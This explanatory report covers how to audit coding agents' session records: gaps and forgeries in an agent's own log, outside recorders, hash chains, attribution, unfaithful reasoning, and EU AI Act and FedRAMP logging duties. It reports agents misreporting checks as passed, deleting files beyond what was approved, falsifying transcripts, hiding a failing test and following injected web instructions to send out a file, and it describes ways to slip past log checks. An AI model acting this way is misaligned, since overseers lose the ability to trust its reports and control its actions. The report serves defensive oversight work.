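An auditor can rely on a session record only as far as someone other than its writer can confirm it. Nobody can do this for most coding agents, because the host program that runs the tool calls also writes the only record of them. Protecting that record from later changes doesn't fix anything that was wrong or missing when it was written. A second record kept outside the agent gives auditors something to check the first against, but it also creates another copy of the developers' work and any passwords in it.

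### Gaps and falsehoods in the agent's own record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep an append-only log that the same software writes. A language model did the audit by reading the frameworks' source code, and a model from another vendor agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

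A record can lose content unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the host program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or one other kind affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each saved record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also checked 365 unaltered records from five agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from the records alone which ones are misleading.

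The risk is greater when a model fills in the log. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a coordinating agent logged checks for undeclared changes, and the researchers found that it had simply recorded some as "yes". After they approved deleting one batch of files, the agent deleted similar files in two rounds without asking. It flagged one round in the log and recorded the other as "yes". At least three times, the agent also took a new inventory that included changes made outside any task, so a later comparison with that inventory would not show them.

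An agent can also falsify its record on purpose, as METR found in some of the Hugging Face transcripts. Claude Code stores its local transcripts as plain text in the developer's home directory, where an agent with the developer's permissions and no sandbox can normally edit them.

Careful reading is a weak defence against tampering. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one passage in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model couldn't tell which of two copies was altered, so readers would probably catch clumsier edits more often.

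### Recording from outside the agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent how many customers renewed last month. The agent writes a script, `report.py`, which fetches every customer's email address from the database. Four records could cover this action.

| Source of the record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's host program | The developer's question, the model's output and the command `python3 report.py` | The query, if the host program doesn't save the script's text |
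| Operating system | The script's process, the files it opened and its connection to the database | The developer's question and, usually, the contents of an encrypted query |
| Network boundary | The destination, the time and the amount of data, plus the query if a proxy can decrypt it | Changes to local files and the reason for the query |
| Database | The query and the account that made it | Who or what was using the account, and where the addresses went next |

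An agent might fetch customers' addresses to remove duplicate customers, or because a web page contained hidden instructions to steal the addresses. The database log would be the same in both cases. An auditor needs the host program's record for the context and an outside record to confirm what happened.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to record both the agent's exchanges with the model and its processes, opened files and network connections. It reads the exchanges before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. It links an action to a model's reply if the process that took the action descends from the agent, if the action follows the reply within about half a second, or if both contain the same file name, address or command.

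In one test, an agent building a C project followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model concluded that the actions didn't fit the task. Recording slowed three ordinary tasks by an average of 2.9%. But Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, without detection or false-alarm rates. The tool also uses timing to guess which events are linked, so it would miss a job that the agent scheduled for an hour later.

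Dai and colleagues tested the comparison more thoroughly. A proxy logged all traffic between the host program and the model, and another recorder logged processes and file changes. A program then compared these logs with the agent's own record, counting anything missing from the agent's record as an omission and anything found only in the agent's record as an invention or an alteration.

The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations using rules fixed before the runs. The check for invented text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set of 115 records, the program found 109 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the unaltered originals until the researchers added more exemptions for text that host programs legitimately write. A team with a new agent will probably need to do similar tuning.

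The researchers also built a host program that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. But a test process also reports success or failure to the operating system through an exit code, and these codes exposed all 11 false results. Exit codes would also reveal the failed test in the invented session from earlier sections, even if the host program had recorded a pass.

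This method has gaps too. An attacker model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the check by reusing genuine sentences from the record, though a one-line change to the program stopped this. The last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so only an exit code can confirm it. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The method also works only if the agent can't write to the outside record or reach the model by another route.

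### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It usually depends on a hash function, which turns any text into a short value. Changing one character produces a different value, and finding a second text with the same value is not practical. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ),

where n is the entry's number and eₙ is its content. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses this arrangement for a log of agents' tool calls. The table applies it to the end of the invented session, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

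| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest`: 1 test failed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | `pytest --ignore=test_timezones.py`: 204 tests passed | 7c1e | b84a |
| 3 | `git push`: server accepted the commit | b84a | 2f90 |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 to "all tests passed". Its hash becomes d35b, which no longer matches the old hash, 7c1e, stored in entry 2. Anyone who can edit the whole log can fix the mismatch by recalculating all three hashes. The new chain is consistent, but its final hash is now 91c6. An auditor can detect the change only with a copy of the original final hash, 2f90, from somewhere the editor couldn't reach.

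Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The auditor therefore needs the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

Storing the latest hash on another server run by the same administrators offers limited protection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor of such a log still has to trust its operator. It would be better to store the hash with a timestamping service or in a public log outside the company.

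The longer the company waits between depositing hashes, the more calls someone could rewrite without contradicting an outside copy. If a coding agent makes six calls a minute and the company deposits a hash once an hour, someone could rewrite up to 360 calls. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots, suggests depositing the latest hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings.

These techniques are decades older than coding agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

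### Why an intact log may still be incomplete

If the host program never records the failed test, the chain starts with the passing run and every hash is correct. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, another coding agent. They made it omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, while it kept a hash chain of its own record. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident system, explicitly states that completeness is not one of the system's goals.

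*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, by comparing two possible histories, that an agent's log can't show whether the agent left something out. With a coding agent, the first history could be that it makes two approved pushes and logs both. In the second, it also makes a third push without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. If it confirms that someone approved every push, it will be wrong about the second. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they cover only what the agent logged.

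The claim that "a person approves every push" is easier to refute than to prove. One authenticated push that is missing from a complete list of approvals refutes it. If part of the list has been lost, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, since the missing approval might have been in the lost part. A company that makes this claim should therefore specify in advance the policy, the repositories and dates, the records that would settle whether the claim is true, and who writes each record.

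### Attributing an action

Outside records often identify only an account. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

Developers create the same problem when they let an agent push code with their own key. The server then logs the developer's name whether the developer or the agent made the push. Giving the agent a separate key would distinguish them, and including the same identifier in the session record and the server's log would connect the push to a session.

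An approval in the session record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the host program that made the call usually recorded the approval as well. Zhao proposes that a separate authorisation server record a person's approval of the exact recipient and attachment before an agent sends an email. For a push, the person would approve the exact repository, branch and commit. One approval could cover a defined batch of calls, which would avoid a prompt for each one. The record still wouldn't show that the person understood what they approved.

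Attribution is harder when a coding agent gives parts of a task to subagents, each with its own instructions. If all their calls carry only the session's identifier, an auditor can see that the session deleted a file but not which subagent did it or what the main agent had asked for. The record needs an identifier for each subagent, the identifier of the agent that started it, and the instructions passed between them. The operating system can link a command to the process that launched it, but it can't distinguish between subagents that share a process.

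### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they produce a tool call. If the record includes this reasoning, experiments give auditors good reason not to treat it as the explanation for the call.

In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

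Such omissions also occur without planted hints. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model planned an alternative history involving President Wilson. In 27 of 30 samples, its reasoning left out how it would portray him. In the other three, the model wrote that he was neutral, although this contradicted the prompt. A reader could not have predicted the portrayal from the reasoning.

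An auditor can still use the model's reasoning to decide where to look, then check it against calls and results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. A long debugging session may depend on written reasoning more than a short question does, so the 20% figure probably doesn't carry over to coding. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites evidence that explanations help predict what models do, but adds that it is still hard to know when they will be unfaithful.

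Reviewers don't always recognize when evidence rests only on the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues had three models cite evidence for their conclusions about a run and label which citations rested on more than that. One model gave that label to about 96% of its citations, but only 41% qualified. The other two also overrated their evidence, by 18 and 46 percentage points.

Actions support narrower but firmer conclusions. In the invented session, the calls and results show that the final answer was misleading and that the model had the information to correct it. They don't show whether the model excluded the file to hide the failure or because it treated the test as irrelevant.

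An auditor could find out whether the failed test mattered by re-running the model many times, both with the failure and with a passing result in its place. If the model excludes the file far more often after the failure, the failed test probably led to the exclusion, though the auditor still wouldn't know why the failure had that effect.

### Secrets, storage and access

A full session record contains whatever the agent read, which may include passwords or patient data, and every backup of the record may contain them too. Software can remove recognisable keys before it saves a record, but it will miss some, and it may remove evidence that the auditor needs. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only what an investigation requires.

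Keeping a second record takes extra space. Dai and colleagues calculate that theirs needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times as large, because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Vendors' copies could serve as a second record that the company's own staff can't alter, at no extra storage cost to the company. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the outside record exactly. But some companies may prefer, for privacy, that the vendor keep nothing. Anthropic normally keeps data from Claude Code's commercial customers for 30 days, but offers zero data retention for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan. A company that chooses this option loses the second record.

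If records are kept only briefly, they may also be deleted before anyone detects a problem. OpenAI, for example, took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. But keeping everything for years would expose more secrets if someone broke into the archive.

As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* stores encrypted content in its log alongside a hash of that content, and the chain covers the hash. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and keeps the rest. An auditor can still verify that the system allowed a certain call at a certain time, but can no longer read the call's data. Unless the system mixes a secret value into the hash, someone could still recover short, predictable data such as a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

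Session records also show how developers work. They contain instructions, timestamps, mistakes and interruptions, which a manager could use to compare employees' speed or skill. Developers who expect this may move awkward questions to a personal account, where the company has no record. A company could reduce the problem by giving only a small security team access and barring the use of records in performance reviews, though developers would have to trust it to follow these rules.

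### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor operation. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the system's output and stop the system.

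Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. They must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

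None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

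These rules probably won't cover most coding agents, because Annex III doesn't list general software development. They could cover an agent that served as a safety component in running an electricity supply, or one that an employer used to assign tasks according to workers' behaviour. An agent that wrote code for a high-risk system probably wouldn't be high-risk itself, though the finished system would have to comply.

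The model that reads the records could be regulated even when the coding agent isn't. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A model that searches sessions for leaked keys has a different purpose from one that ranks developers by their mistakes, but both could read the same transcripts. A company that starts using its audit tool to evaluate staff may therefore take on new duties.

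Article 12 also does not solve the main problem of trust. Zhao objects that it requires logging without specifying which records, or whose records, would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may partly fill this gap. As of September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### A comparison with ordinary security logs

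Security standards already cover much of what these records need. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists 56 controls and enhancements from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue. FedRAMP assigns many of them to Classes B, C and D, with the most in Class D.

| Subject | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FedRAMP |
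|---|---|---|
| Content | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Type, time, place, source and outcome of each event, and the identities involved |
| Protection from changes | Not specified in Article 12 | Protection from unauthorised changes in all three classes, with cryptography in Class D |
| Separate storage | Not specified in Article 12 | A physically different system or component in Class D |
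| Proof of who acted | No general rule in Article 12 | Evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed the action, in Class D |
| Retention | At least six months for deployers | A period the organisation chooses |

In FedRAMP's Classes C and D, only selected privileged users may manage the logging. The catalogue also has a control that requires legal advice on recording users' sessions. Another limits personal information in records, but FedRAMP doesn't assign it to any class.

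All three classes require an alert when logging fails. An optional control also shuts the system down, fully or partly, unless another logging system can take over. This control would suit a team that has replaced approval prompts with later audits, because if an agent keeps working without a log, its actions are neither approved beforehand nor audited afterwards.

The standard's list of required content doesn't include the reason for an action. A server log could therefore contain everything on the list without showing whether anyone had requested a push. The Codex export doesn't show this either with its default settings.
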